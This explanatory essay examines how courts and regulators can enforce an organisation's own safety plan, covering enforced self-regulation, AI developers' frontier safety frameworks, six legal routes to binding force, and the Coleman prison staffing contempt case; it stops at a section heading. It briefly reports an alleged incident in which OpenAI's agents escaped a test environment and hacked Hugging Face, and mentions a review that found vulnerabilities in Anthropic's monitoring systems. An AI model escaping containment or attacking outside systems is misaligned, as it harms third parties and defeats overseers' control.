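# Enforcing an organisation's own safety plan through courts and regulators

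## What does it mean to enforce an organisation's own safety plan?

A self-authored safety plan is a document an organisation writes to set out the measures it will take to prevent harm. Prison systems, city governments, utilities and offshore operators write such plans, and since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have written them too. Enforcing a plan means using a court or regulator to make the organisation follow it.

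Suppose an AI developer's safety plan promises to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the developer falls behind schedule and ships a model untested. If the promise is purely voluntary, the developer had no legal duty to test. Nobody outside the company is entitled to have a court or regulator hear a complaint, and no fine or order follows. The worst the company faces is embarrassment. Another law may still apply, since a customer's contract might repeat the promise or a consumer-protection statute might treat it as a false claim, but the company would then be liable under that contract or statute rather than under the plan itself.

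Outsiders may not even learn that the test never happened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a preprint on AI governance, uses a definition of accountability from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens that addresses this problem. Under this definition, an organisation is accountable when others can observe its conduct and a competent body can both require it to justify that conduct and impose consequences.

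An organisation can also rewrite its voluntary plan alone and at any time, so the plan binds it only for as long as it chooses. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety plan of the developer Anthropic. The first dates from September 2023, and four came out between February and May 2026. Revision may be sensible in a field that moves this fast.

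### Why let the organisation write the plan?

The state has trouble writing the rules itself because it usually knows less about the hazards than the people who run the site, and because one rule fits many different sites badly.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite made both points in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article that still shapes discussion of the subject. It compared government and company inspections of the same drug factory, the Australian subsidiary of an American firm. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. The firm's headquarters sent a team, normally of three people, for two unannounced visits a year, each lasting more than a week. Company inspectors could also do things that no official had the legal power to do, such as slipping an understrength sample into a production run to see whether the laboratory would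 catch it.

Braithwaite's example of a badly fitting rule comes from accounting. Most countries told companies to keep "true and fair" accounts, a standard so loose that any defendant could find an eminent accountant to defend its books. Detailed rules would have been easier to enforce, but no single set suits both a bank and a manufacturer. Braithwaite proposed having each company write its own detailed accounting rules and punishing departures from them. These rules can be short and specific, and a prosecutor can prove a breach of a specific rule, so they might be easier to enforce than general ones.

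Braithwaite did not believe that companies would regulate themselves if left alone. He thought they were better than the state at finding problems but no more willing to act on them. A voluntary programme, in his view, would stop violations that lost the company money, those that made no financial difference, and even a few that were profitable in the short term. For the rest, he expected managers to ignore their own safety staff.

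### Enforced self-regulation

His proposal, enforced self-regulation, is meant to use companies' knowledge of their own operations while supplying the will to enforce the rules. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up an internal compliance group to police the rules, and government inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group instead of inspecting the factory floor. Breaking an approved rule is an offense. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

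Braithwaite attached conditions to his proposal. The legislature has to set minimum standards that no company's rules may undercut, and some limits should not be open to local bargaining. For example, he wanted one national ceiling for dust in coal mines, and he wanted any mine that could not meet it to close. The company has to be large enough to pay for a compliance group with real independence, and the state has to keep some inspectors of its own. He conceded that companies would try to write loopholes into their rules. He had no full answer to this, though he suspected that long, complicated government rules leave more loopholes. Much of his evidence came from interviews with over 200 senior executives, often under a promise of confidentiality, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

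Parts of the scheme already existed in American mining. Mine operators wrote their own roof-support plans, and a federal agency approved them. In 1981, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the government had approved.

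Oil companies had to write plans for preventing spills, but here nobody in government approved the plans beforehand. An engineer certified each plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read it only if oil spilled. The law still allowed penalties of $5,000 for each day a company departed from its plan. In a third case, a federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that departed from the specifications in its own application for an emissions certificate, although Chrysler argued that the cars still met the federal emission limits. If that principle holds generally, an enforcer need not show that departing from a plan harmed anyone, which matters a great deal when the plan exists to prevent a rare disaster.

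### Management-based regulation

Two decades later, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, asked when this kind of rule works better than the alternatives. They sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or the steps. Performance-based rules prescribe the result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based rules require the firm to plan, which includes identifying its hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting failures. This category is wider than Braithwaite's because it includes schemes in which no agency approves the plan, and even a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that required firms to write a plan but did not require them to follow it.

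Coglianese and Lazer expect planning rules to work best when no prescribed method suits every firm, because the firms differ or their technology keeps changing, and when the regulator cannot easily measure the result it cares about. Food safety meets both conditions. The Food and Drug Administration found that no two fruit-juice processors worked in the same way, and some perishable food has to leave the plant before its laboratory results are ready. Chemical accidents are so rare that a regulator has almost nothing to measure until one happens.

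Deciding exactly what to compel is harder. In one model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Planning then reveals M, the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Before planning, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M).

| | Carrying out the plan pays the firm (M > 0) | It costs the firm (M < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worth its cost (E(M) > C) | No mandate needed | Compel the firm to carry out the plan |
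| Planning does not look worth its cost (E(M) < C) | Compel planning only | Compel both |

They think the bottom right-hand case is probably the most common. In the top right-hand case, enforcement can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and otherwise expects nothing. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now let a regulator enforce whatever plans firms choose to write. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm does better not to plan. Enforcing plans without also requiring them can therefore leave the public with fewer plans, or with plans that omit the expensive findings.

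All of this assumes that the regulator can tell a good plan from a poor one, and often it can't. The US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to find and control the points where contamination could arise. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's analysis of its own hazards was incomplete. Such schemes may still reduce harm. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think the results are worth having but too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection.

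### What courts and regulators can do

If the law has turned the testing promise into a duty and the developer breaks that duty, a regulator or a public lawyer can seek a *civil penalty*, which is money the company pays to the state for breaking a legal rule. This doesn't require a criminal conviction. The $5,000 a day for oil companies was a civil penalty.

Besides penalising an organisation for what it has already done, a court can direct what it does next by issuing an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, a court could order a developer to test a model, or to stop selling it until it has been tested. Often the two sides settle before the judge decides. If the judge enters their settlement as a court order, it becomes a *consent decree*, and a party that breaks it disobeys the court as well as breaking the agreement. Braithwaite noted that the Securities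 and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had commonly used consent decrees to make companies monitor themselves.

*Contempt* is a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order, and it can lead to fines or other sanctions. Judges cannot regularly inspect a prison or a data centre themselves, so the court or the parties may appoint a *monitor*, an outside person or team who checks compliance and reports on it but does not run the organisation. A *receiver* is a person to whom the court gives some or all of the managers' powers.

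### Frontier safety frameworks

The AI industry's version of the self-authored plan is the frontier safety framework, which sets out how a developer will test its most capable models and what safeguards it will apply at stated levels of risk. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, then the developer will apply stated protections. These may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), limits on who may use it, or a pause in development or release. The frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, and with models that act autonomously, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

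Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to the latest count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. The agreement was voluntary, so nobody could compel signatories to publish.

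In almost every framework the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models under stronger safeguards because they could not rule out from their own testing that the models would help someone make biological weapons. If-then commitments are meant to trigger safeguards in this way, but the developer decides whether the condition is met, and another developer with the same test results could have decided differently without contradicting its plan. Bengio and colleagues report that the field has no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a capability to a level of risk, and that in many frameworks the thresholds are only implicit. They also cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, with the weakest record on securing model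 weights.

Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies' safety work. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Reviews like these inform the public, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

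By Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions, frontier AI is a natural candidate for management-based regulation. The technology changes within months, and nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to measure the outcome that matters most. The main difficulty is that regulators would have to judge plans when experts have not agreed on what a good one contains. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. California did so with SB 53, in force since January 2026.

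### From promise to penalty

Enforcing a self-authored plan has four stages: writing, binding, checking and sanctioning. In writing the plan, the developer has to make its promise to test definite enough that it can be broken. "We will test each model before release" meets that standard, but "we will test where appropriate" probably does not. Binding gives the promise legal force through a statute, contract, settlement or court order, and establishes who may complain of a breach and whether the developer may still change the wording. Checking means that somebody other than the developer finds out whether the test took place and whether it was serious. Sanctioning sets a deadline for fixing the failure and a penalty for missing that deadline, large enough that the developer does not gain by skipping the test.

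## By which legal routes does a voluntary plan become binding?

A promise such as "we will test every model before release" becomes legally binding only through one of six things outside the plan: a court order, a statute, a regulator's approval, deception law, a contract, or the part of public law that holds government bodies to their own rules. Few of the leading cases concern safety plans. The rest involve parties such as an insurance agent, Idaho farmers and people facing deportation, but their reasoning also applies to safety plans.

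### A court order adopts the plan

Organisations often make safety promises to settle lawsuits, but in American federal courts a promise made in front of a judge may not have the force of a court order. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America* (1994), an agent sued an insurer that had ended his contract. The two sides settled near the end of the trial and recited the terms to the judge in chambers. The judge then signed an order dismissing the case, but the order did not mention the settlement. When the parties later disagreed over whether Kokkonen had to return some files, the judge ordered him to comply, claiming an "inherent power" to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the judge had no such power.

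Under *Kokkonen*, a federal court can enforce a settlement as its own order only if the dismissal order sets out the settlement's terms or retains the court's jurisdiction over the agreement. The judge's "mere awareness and approval" of the terms is not enough. Without either step, the settlement is an ordinary contract, and a party that wants to enforce it usually has to bring a new case in state court.

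A drafting mistake of this kind can surface decades later. Plaintiffs who had settled with the United States in 1985 persuaded a trial judge in 2014 to enforce the agreement. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the judge had no jurisdiction because the 1985 dismissal order neither included the settlement's terms nor reserved the power to enforce them. The original judge had signed the settlement, but more than three weeks after the case ended, which was too late to give the court jurisdiction.

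A second rule, Rule 65(d) in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires the judge to give reasons for every injunction, state its terms specifically, and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail "and not by referring to the complaint or other document". An appeals-court opinion in the legal database Justia explains that these requirements matter because people need notice of what the order prohibits. The federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois therefore tells lawyers to draft each injunction as a separate document that incorporates nothing else by reference.

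This makes it hard for a judge to adopt a safety plan as a whole. An order that read "the defendant shall comply with its safety framework" would describe the required acts only by referring to another document. The judge would have to write the commitments into the order, and some might be too vague to enforce that way. The Fifth Circuit recently found an injunction not specific enough even though it required a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams, along with all its other women's varsity teams. An order to "maintain appropriate testing" would probably also be too vague.

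Copying the commitments into the order also fixes their wording, so if the developer later rewrites its framework, the order stays the same until the court changes it. Unlike the plan, an injunction also binds the company's officers, employees and agents once they have actual notice of it. An executive who knows of the order and ships an untested model anyway personally risks being held in contempt.

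*Kokkonen* and Rule 65(d) apply in federal court. State courts, where much consumer-protection litigation takes place, have their own rules on both points.

### A statute penalises departure from the plan

A legislature can make it an offence or a civil violation to depart from a plan, as the American rules on oil-spill plans did. California's SB 53 does the same for AI. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

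The enforcer has to show that the statute covers the organisation, that the plan contained the promise, and that the organisation broke it. It does not have to show that anyone relied on the promise or was harmed. If the plan promised testing only "where appropriate", the attorney general would also have to prove that testing was appropriate, and the first witnesses would be the developer's own staff.

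### A regulator's approval gives the plan legal force

Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them, called a state implementation plan. The state must give public notice and hold hearings before it adopts the plan (*Comm. for a Better Arvin v. EPA*, 9th Cir. 2015). The EPA then reviews the plan and may approve it fully, partly or conditionally (*Association of Irritated Residents v. EPA*, 9th Cir.). An approved plan has the force of federal law, and the state can no longer change it alone.

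The Ninth Circuit's *Safe Air for Everyone v. EPA* (2007) shows how strictly a court may read a plan once it is binding. Bluegrass farmers in northern Idaho burn the residue in their fields after harvest, and the smoke had driven some people with lung conditions from their homes. Idaho's 1972 plan allowed this burning within limits. In 1993, Idaho revised the plan to ban all open burning except for listed categories, which no longer included field burning. The farmers kept burning. In 2005, the EPA approved an amendment that added field burning to the list. It called the amendment a clarification because, it said, Idaho had never intended a ban. To support this, the agency relied on state laws, reports and agreements, and on its own past understanding of the plan.

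The court rejected this approach. Once the EPA had approved the plan, it was federal law, and the state's intent could not override its plain words. The judges threw out the EPA's approval of the amendment and told the agency to reconsider it as a real change. That test is harder to pass because the agency may not approve a revision that would interfere with meeting the air-quality standards. If a regulator had approved an AI framework on the same terms, a developer could not easily argue that "every model" was never meant to include updated versions of old models.

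A plan's wording can also prevent a commitment from becoming binding. The *Safe Air* judges relied on an earlier case about public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which campaigners wanted to hold the authorities to a 15% rise in ridership. The plan described the increase only as a "target", and the court held that this wording did not create a duty to achieve it. Safety frameworks contain many statements about what a company aims or expects to do, and on this reasoning regulatory approval would not turn them into obligations.

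Anything the organisation leaves out of the approved document is also hard to enforce. In *Better Arvin*, California relied on its own vehicle-emission standards for part of the reductions in its plans, but left the standards out of the plans. According to a summary of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the EPA broke the law by approving the plans without them. An AI company would leave a similar gap if it promised in its framework to run "our standard evaluations" but kept the list in an internal file that it could edit at will.

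Once the EPA approves a state's plan under the Clean Air Act, outsiders can sue in two ways. They can challenge the EPA for approving a weak plan, as the petitioners did in both *Safe Air* and *Better Arvin*. Environmental groups recently won another such challenge over California's backup measures. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Must Re-Evaluate Clean Air Requirements in California's San Joaquin Valley*, this was the third time the Ninth Circuit had rejected the agency's attempts to weaken the rules on those measures. Earthjustice represented the groups, so its account is partisan. Outsiders can also use the Act's citizen-suit provision to sue the state for breaking its plan. In the Ninth Circuit case *El Comité v. Warmerdam* (2008), a coalition of community organisations tried to use that provision against California officials who, it argued, had not adopted the regulations the plan required.

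### Deception law treats the promise as a claim to the public

No order, statute or approval is necessary if the published promise misleads people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) breaks deception into three parts:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
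2. The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

Several details of the test favour the enforcer. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead, so it need not find anyone who was misled. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. "We will test every model before release" fits both categories. Fair's (2019) outline of FTC law adds that the agency need not prove actual injury and can ask a federal court for an injunction.

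Other details favour the company. The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, so it probably would not act on a claim like "we put safety first". A company is also not responsible for every odd reading of its words. An old FTC case quoted in the statement gives the example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The harder problem is that a safety framework does not look much like an advertisement. The FTC (2016) confined a later policy statement on deceptive advertising to commercial speech, and a developer could argue that its framework is meant for researchers and governments and has nothing to do with sales. That argument would be weaker if the company repeated the promise on its product pages or in pitches to business customers. The company may also have been sincere when it promised future tests, and changing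 its plans is not in itself a lie. The FTC does list "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive, but testing a model is not quite a service that the customer buys. An enforcer has the strongest case when the company kept the promise on its website after it had stopped testing.

California is now trying this kind of argument under state law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The promises include assurances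 that OpenAI tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and that claim would not depend on any promise by the company. A win for California would therefore not necessarily show that published safety promises bind a developer.

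Deception law prohibits a mismatch between what a company says and what it does. Even after clearly losing a case, a company can therefore comply either by testing its models or by no longer saying that it tests them, unless the judge also orders safeguards, as Bonta is asking.

### A signed agreement creates contractual duties

A plan that a company only publishes is not normally a contract, because nobody has agreed to give the company anything in return. The promise becomes contractually binding when the company puts it in an agreement with somebody who does, such as a business customer paying for access to a model or a public authority that agrees to drop a lawsuit. OpenAI's agreement with California is a signed commitment of this general sort.

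*Kokkonen* also covers settlements that never become court orders. The Supreme Court treated the agreement as a contract, made partly in exchange for dismissing the lawsuit. If one side broke it, the other could still ask a state court for damages or for specific performance, an order to do what the contract says.

Both remedies are awkward for a safety promise. Damages compensate for a loss, and a customer who bought an untested model that worked well would struggle to show one. Specific performance fits better, but judges have discretion over whether to order it, and somebody has to sue while the test would still matter. Generally, only the parties to a contract and anyone it was clearly meant to benefit can enforce it, which will usually exclude the people most at risk from an untested model.

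A contract has a clear advantage over a published plan because the company cannot rewrite the contract alone, unless it reserved the right to do so. Customers should therefore check whether their contract copies out the testing promise or merely links to "our safety framework, as updated from time to time".

### Public law holds an authority to its own rules

Government bodies are in a different position, because courts may hold them to rules that they wrote themselves and could have written differently. The American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi did not dispute that the government could deport him, but he asked it to suspend the deportation. The Attorney General's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgment on such requests. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already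 settled the matter by circulating a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted deported. Accardi's side offered evidence that the immigration commissioner had told his previous lawyer that nothing could be done for a man on that list.

Five of the nine justices held that Accardi should have a chance to prove this. The Attorney General had given the Board its discretion by regulation, and while that regulation remained in force he could not dictate the Board's decisions. The four dissenters thought this absurd. The Attorney General had created the Board, appointed its members and could review anything it did, so they considered its decisions his own. They also saw suspension as an act of mercy, like a pardon, that nobody has a legal right to.

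Accardi won a new hearing but gained little from it, because the trial judge found that the Board's members had made up their own minds, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955. The ruling that gave him the hearing depended on regulations that had the force of law. Later courts have gone further. In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), a federal appeals court wrote that an agency must also follow rules it adopted without making them formal regulations, if they govern other people's interests. But the government can still repeal a rule before it acts.

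British courts apply a similar principle to published policies. *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2011, concerned foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation. The Home Secretary's published policy was to presume in favour of releasing them. In April 2006 news broke that officials had released 1,013 foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. The department then began to detain nearly all those awaiting deportation under a new policy, which it kept secret for two years, and it released 15 between December 2006 and July 2008.

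By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer accepted that the secret policy could not lawfully contradict the published one. Lord Dyson stated the rule that a decision-maker must follow a published policy unless there are good reasons not to. A majority found that the government had falsely imprisoned both claimants. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2011), it awarded each of them £1, a sum English law uses to recognise a wrong without compensating for a loss.

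The British rule is looser than *Accardi* in one respect, because an authority may depart from its policy for a good reason. It must leave room to do so, since a policy with no exceptions is unlawful. If the policy has given somebody a legitimate expectation, the authority must show that its departure is a proportionate way of serving a competing public interest, according to a later UK Supreme Court judgment. The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and principles* explains that judges must also withhold a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, except in cases of exceptional public interest. A city that skipped a safety check could use that rule if it showed that the check would almost certainly have changed nothing.

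No equivalent general doctrine binds a company to its internal policy. Courts justify the rule for public bodies by principles about public power, namely equal treatment under the law and freedom from arbitrary decisions by officials. A company does not owe the public those duties merely because it has written a policy, so a claim against an AI developer has to rest on one of the other five routes.

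### One promise, six routes

Suppose the developer has promised "we will test every model before release" and then releases a model without testing it.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | The party that obtained the order | The order itself spells out the testing duty; the developer knew of it and released the model untested | Contempt, which can bring fines or stricter orders |
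| Statute (SB 53) | California's attorney general only | The law covers this developer, its framework contained the promise, and it did not test | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Regulator's approval (if a law modelled on the Clean Air Act existed for AI) | The regulator, and private groups if the law allows citizen suits | The approved text required the test, and the developer skipped it | Penalties or an injunction, depending on the law |
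| Deception law | The FTC, or a state attorney general under state law | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material to them (the FTC's test) | An injunction; in some states, civil penalties too |
| Contract | The other party to the agreement | The agreement contained the promise and the developer broke it; for more than token damages, a loss as well | Damages, or an order to carry out the test |
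| Public law | A person whom the decision affects, and only against a public body | The authority broke a rule still in force, or departed from its published policy without good reason | Usually a new decision, seldom much money; no claim against a private developer |

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation in a deception claim under state law. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. A false statement that reached a million customers might count as one violation or a million.

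The routes also differ in what happens if the developer sees that it will miss the test and deletes the promise a week before release. A court order or a plan approved by a regulator would still bind the developer, since only the court or the regulator can change it. A contract would bind it until the other party agreed to an amendment. Under a statute, the effect depends on the rules for revising plans. A law that penalised departures but let developers revise their plans at will would penalise only those that failed to revise the plan first. Deception law gives the weakest protection against deletion. The developer may still be liable for misleading customers with the old promise, but once it has plainly withdrawn that promise, it can release the next model untested without deceiving anybody.

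## How do courts hold public bodies to plans those bodies wrote?

An American judge who finds that a public institution has broken the law often asks the institution to help draft the remedy. California's prisons have worked under such an arrangement since the 1990s because of a mental health care lawsuit now called *Coleman v. Newsom*. The court has tried an outside monitor, detailed orders, fines of more than $100 million and, since September 2025, a takeover of the prisons' mental health service.

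A court in this position must decide whether the plan is good enough, which requires a standard from outside the plan, and whether the institution followed it, which requires facts about what the institution did. The American meat inspectors described earlier could address only the second question. The *Coleman* court has addressed both, though most of the dispute has been over the second.

### Why ask the defendant for a plan?

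Prisoners with serious mental disorders sued California's top officials in 1990, as Judge Milan Smith (2025) recounted for the Ninth Circuit in *Coleman v. Newsom*. After a trial in 1995, the federal trial court held that the state had been deliberately indifferent to the prisoners' mental health needs, violating the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The court attributed the violation to failures throughout the prison system, which it could not fix by ordering treatment for a few people.

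The ruling established that the state was breaking the law, but it did not specify how many psychiatrists a prison needs or what care each kind of patient should get. The judge could have written those rules alone, but like the government regulators in Braithwaite's article, he knew less than the people on site. The court instead appointed a *special master*, an outside expert who helped the state plan a better system and then monitored its progress. Involving the state also has a tactical advantage, since a public body that helped write a plan cannot as easily call it unworkable.

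The state and the special master wrote the Program Guide, a set of policies describing the services that prisoners should receive at each level of illness. They completed it in 1997 and have updated it several times. The court ruled that the Guide represented what the state had to do to remedy the Eighth Amendment violations. It also ordered the state to follow the Guide, according to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*, a case summary by lawyers for the prisoners. From then on, the prisoners could complain that the state had disobeyed an order, without having to prove that each failing was unconstitutional.

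A judge assessing an AI developer's framework would have no such agreed standard to measure it against.

### From a care plan to a limit on empty posts

The Program Guide did not expressly regulate staffing, but it soon became clear that the state could not deliver the promised care without many more clinicians. The court therefore began to limit the vacancy rate, the share of authorised posts that are unfilled.

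| Year | What the court did | Vacancy rate at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Set limits of 25% for psychiatrists and 10% for social workers | |
| 2002 | Set a 10% limit for psychiatrists and psychologists, and kept it for social workers | |
| 2008–09 | Ordered the state to write a formal staffing plan | 22–36% for all mental health staff; 30–54% for psychiatrists |
| 2012 | | About 29% |
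| 2017 | Gave the state until the end of 2018 to comply completely | Above 10% overall; about 33% for psychologists and psychiatrists |
| 2023 | Announced a schedule of fines | |
| 2024 | Held state officials in contempt | Above 29% for the five main staff groups |

The five groups are psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, recreation therapists and medical assistants.

To calculate a vacancy rate, the court also has to know how many posts there should be. California's Legislative Analyst's Office explains in *Addressing Chronic Vacancies In Prison Mental Health Care* (2026) that the state has to use agreed ratios of staff to patients. For example, the prisons need one clinical psychologist for every 157 patients in the basic outpatient programme and one for every 30 in the more intensive one. If the number of patients goes up, so does the number of posts, and the state has to hire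 more people to keep its vacancy rate the same.

A limit like this makes the second job much easier, because a court can use a staff list to check whether more than a tenth of a prison's posts are empty, whereas judging whether its psychiatric care is adequate takes expertise. But the vacancy rate is only an indirect measure of care, since a fully staffed prison could still treat its patients badly. The prisoners' lawyers therefore had to connect the two, and at the contempt hearings they presented evidence that recent shortages had caused a spike in self-harm.

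The vacancy rate also depends on more than hiring. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks vacancies grew in 2022 partly because the previous year's budget had created new posts. Some posts are tied to the number of inpatient beds, occupied or not. The state has funded 455 beds for psychiatric crises, but it expects to fill an average of only 298 in 2026–27. The state keeps hundreds more inpatient beds open than it expects to need, which makes its own hiring target harder to reach.

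### How the court calculated the fines

The state missed the clear deadline in the 2017 order and was still in breach four years later. In February 2023 Judge Kimberly Mueller, who was by then overseeing the case, announced that fines would start to accumulate at the end of March but would not yet be collected. If they accumulated for three months in a row, she would hold hearings on whether to find the state in contempt and make it pay.

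The monthly fine came from a simple formula:

*fine = 2 × average monthly salary × number of posts the state would have to fill to reach the 10% limit*

In April 2024 the state had filled 70.5% of its 2,254 authorised posts, according to Law360's *Calif. Sanctioned $111M In 30-Year Prison Staffing Case*. About 665 posts were therefore empty, roughly 440 more than the 225 or so that a 10% vacancy rate would have allowed. If the average salary were $10,000 a month (an invented figure), the state would be saving $4.4 million a month on those 440 posts, and the formula would double this to $8.8 million. The real calculation treated each of the five staff groups separately, because each had its own 10% limit.

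Mueller held five days of hearings and issued tentative findings in March 2024. She then gave the two sides 60 days to settle, but mediation failed. On 25 June 2024 she held state officials in contempt and ordered the state to pay $111,939,244 within 30 days. California was trying to close a multibillion-dollar budget deficit at the time, according to KFF Health News' *US Judge Finds California in Contempt Over Prison Mental Health Staffing*.

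The contempt finding named three officeholders, but in an order filed under an older name for the case, *Coleman, et al v. Schwarzenegger, et al*, the court explained that the finding reflected years of failure by whoever had held those offices. A new prison director therefore becomes responsible for the existing orders and for past failures to obey them. This stops a public body from escaping an order by changing its leaders, but it also leaves individual officials with little to fear personally.

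The same document describes another staffing plan, which the prison department wrote for its psychiatric inpatient units. In October 2023 the court ordered the department to comply with that plan within six months, again with a maximum vacancy rate of 10%. In June 2024 the court found that the department had not complied, and fines were building up for that failure too.

### Could the state have hired enough clinicians?

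The state never claimed to have met the 10% limit. It argued that it had done everything it reasonably could and, as a separate defence, that a national shortage of mental health workers made full compliance impossible. The state had the burden of proving both defences.

The first defence, substantial compliance, is available to a party that took "all reasonable steps" to obey and whose remaining violations were technical or inadvertent. California showed that it had raised salaries, attended new hiring events, expanded remote psychiatry and started a remote service for psychologists and social workers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that these steps were significant, but the state had to show that it had taken every reasonable step.

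The prisoners' lawyers pointed to several steps the department had not taken. Prison clinicians testified that colleagues often quit over heavy workloads, excessive paperwork and poor security. Some worked in converted cells without windows, in old and unheated prisons. The special master had warned about working conditions in 2020. The department was also so slow to contact job applicants that it lost some before offering an interview. The state did not rebut this evidence, and its main expert, a labour economist, said she was not familiar with the working conditions.

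The violations were also substantial. Over the 14 months before the contempt order, the vacancy rate for psychologists never fell below 35%. For social workers it ranged from 17% to 29%, and for medical assistants from 14% to 43%. The state had come close to the limit only for psychiatrists and recreation therapists.

Impossibility is harder to prove. In the Ninth Circuit, a party has to show that it literally could not obey the order, not just that obeying would be difficult or expensive. The state's economist testified that higher pay was unlikely to attract many more people, but when the lawyers asked whether she thought it was impossible to hire psychologists, she said she was "not offering that opinion". Evidence from around the time of her testimony also suggested that the state could have met the limit for two of the groups by hiring only 18 medical assistants and 63 social workers,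 in a system with more than 2,000 posts.

California also cited a ruling by a different federal appeals court, which the state read as excusing anyone who had made all reasonable efforts. Judge Smith answered that this argument would repeat the first defence, which the state had already lost. He added that the other court's ruling did not bind the Ninth Circuit and that the U.S. Supreme Court had arguably overturned it.

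Later evidence mostly supports the courts. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature and was not a party to the case, concluded in 2026 that prison pay already seemed to match or exceed market rates, so the economist may have been right about salaries. But the office found many other measures the state could try. The court allowed up to half of the clinicians treating outpatients to work remotely, yet even under a planned expansion only about 30% would. The office also suggested recruiting in other states and moving patients to prisons where clinicians are easier to find.

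The prison department could not take all of these steps on its own. Letting clinicians work with out-of-state licences would require a change in the law, and letting them treat patients from outside California would require the court's permission. The state's economist had said that many of the remaining solutions were outside the department's control, and she was right about these two. But the state was wrong to leave so many of the other steps untried.

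### Were the fines a punishment?

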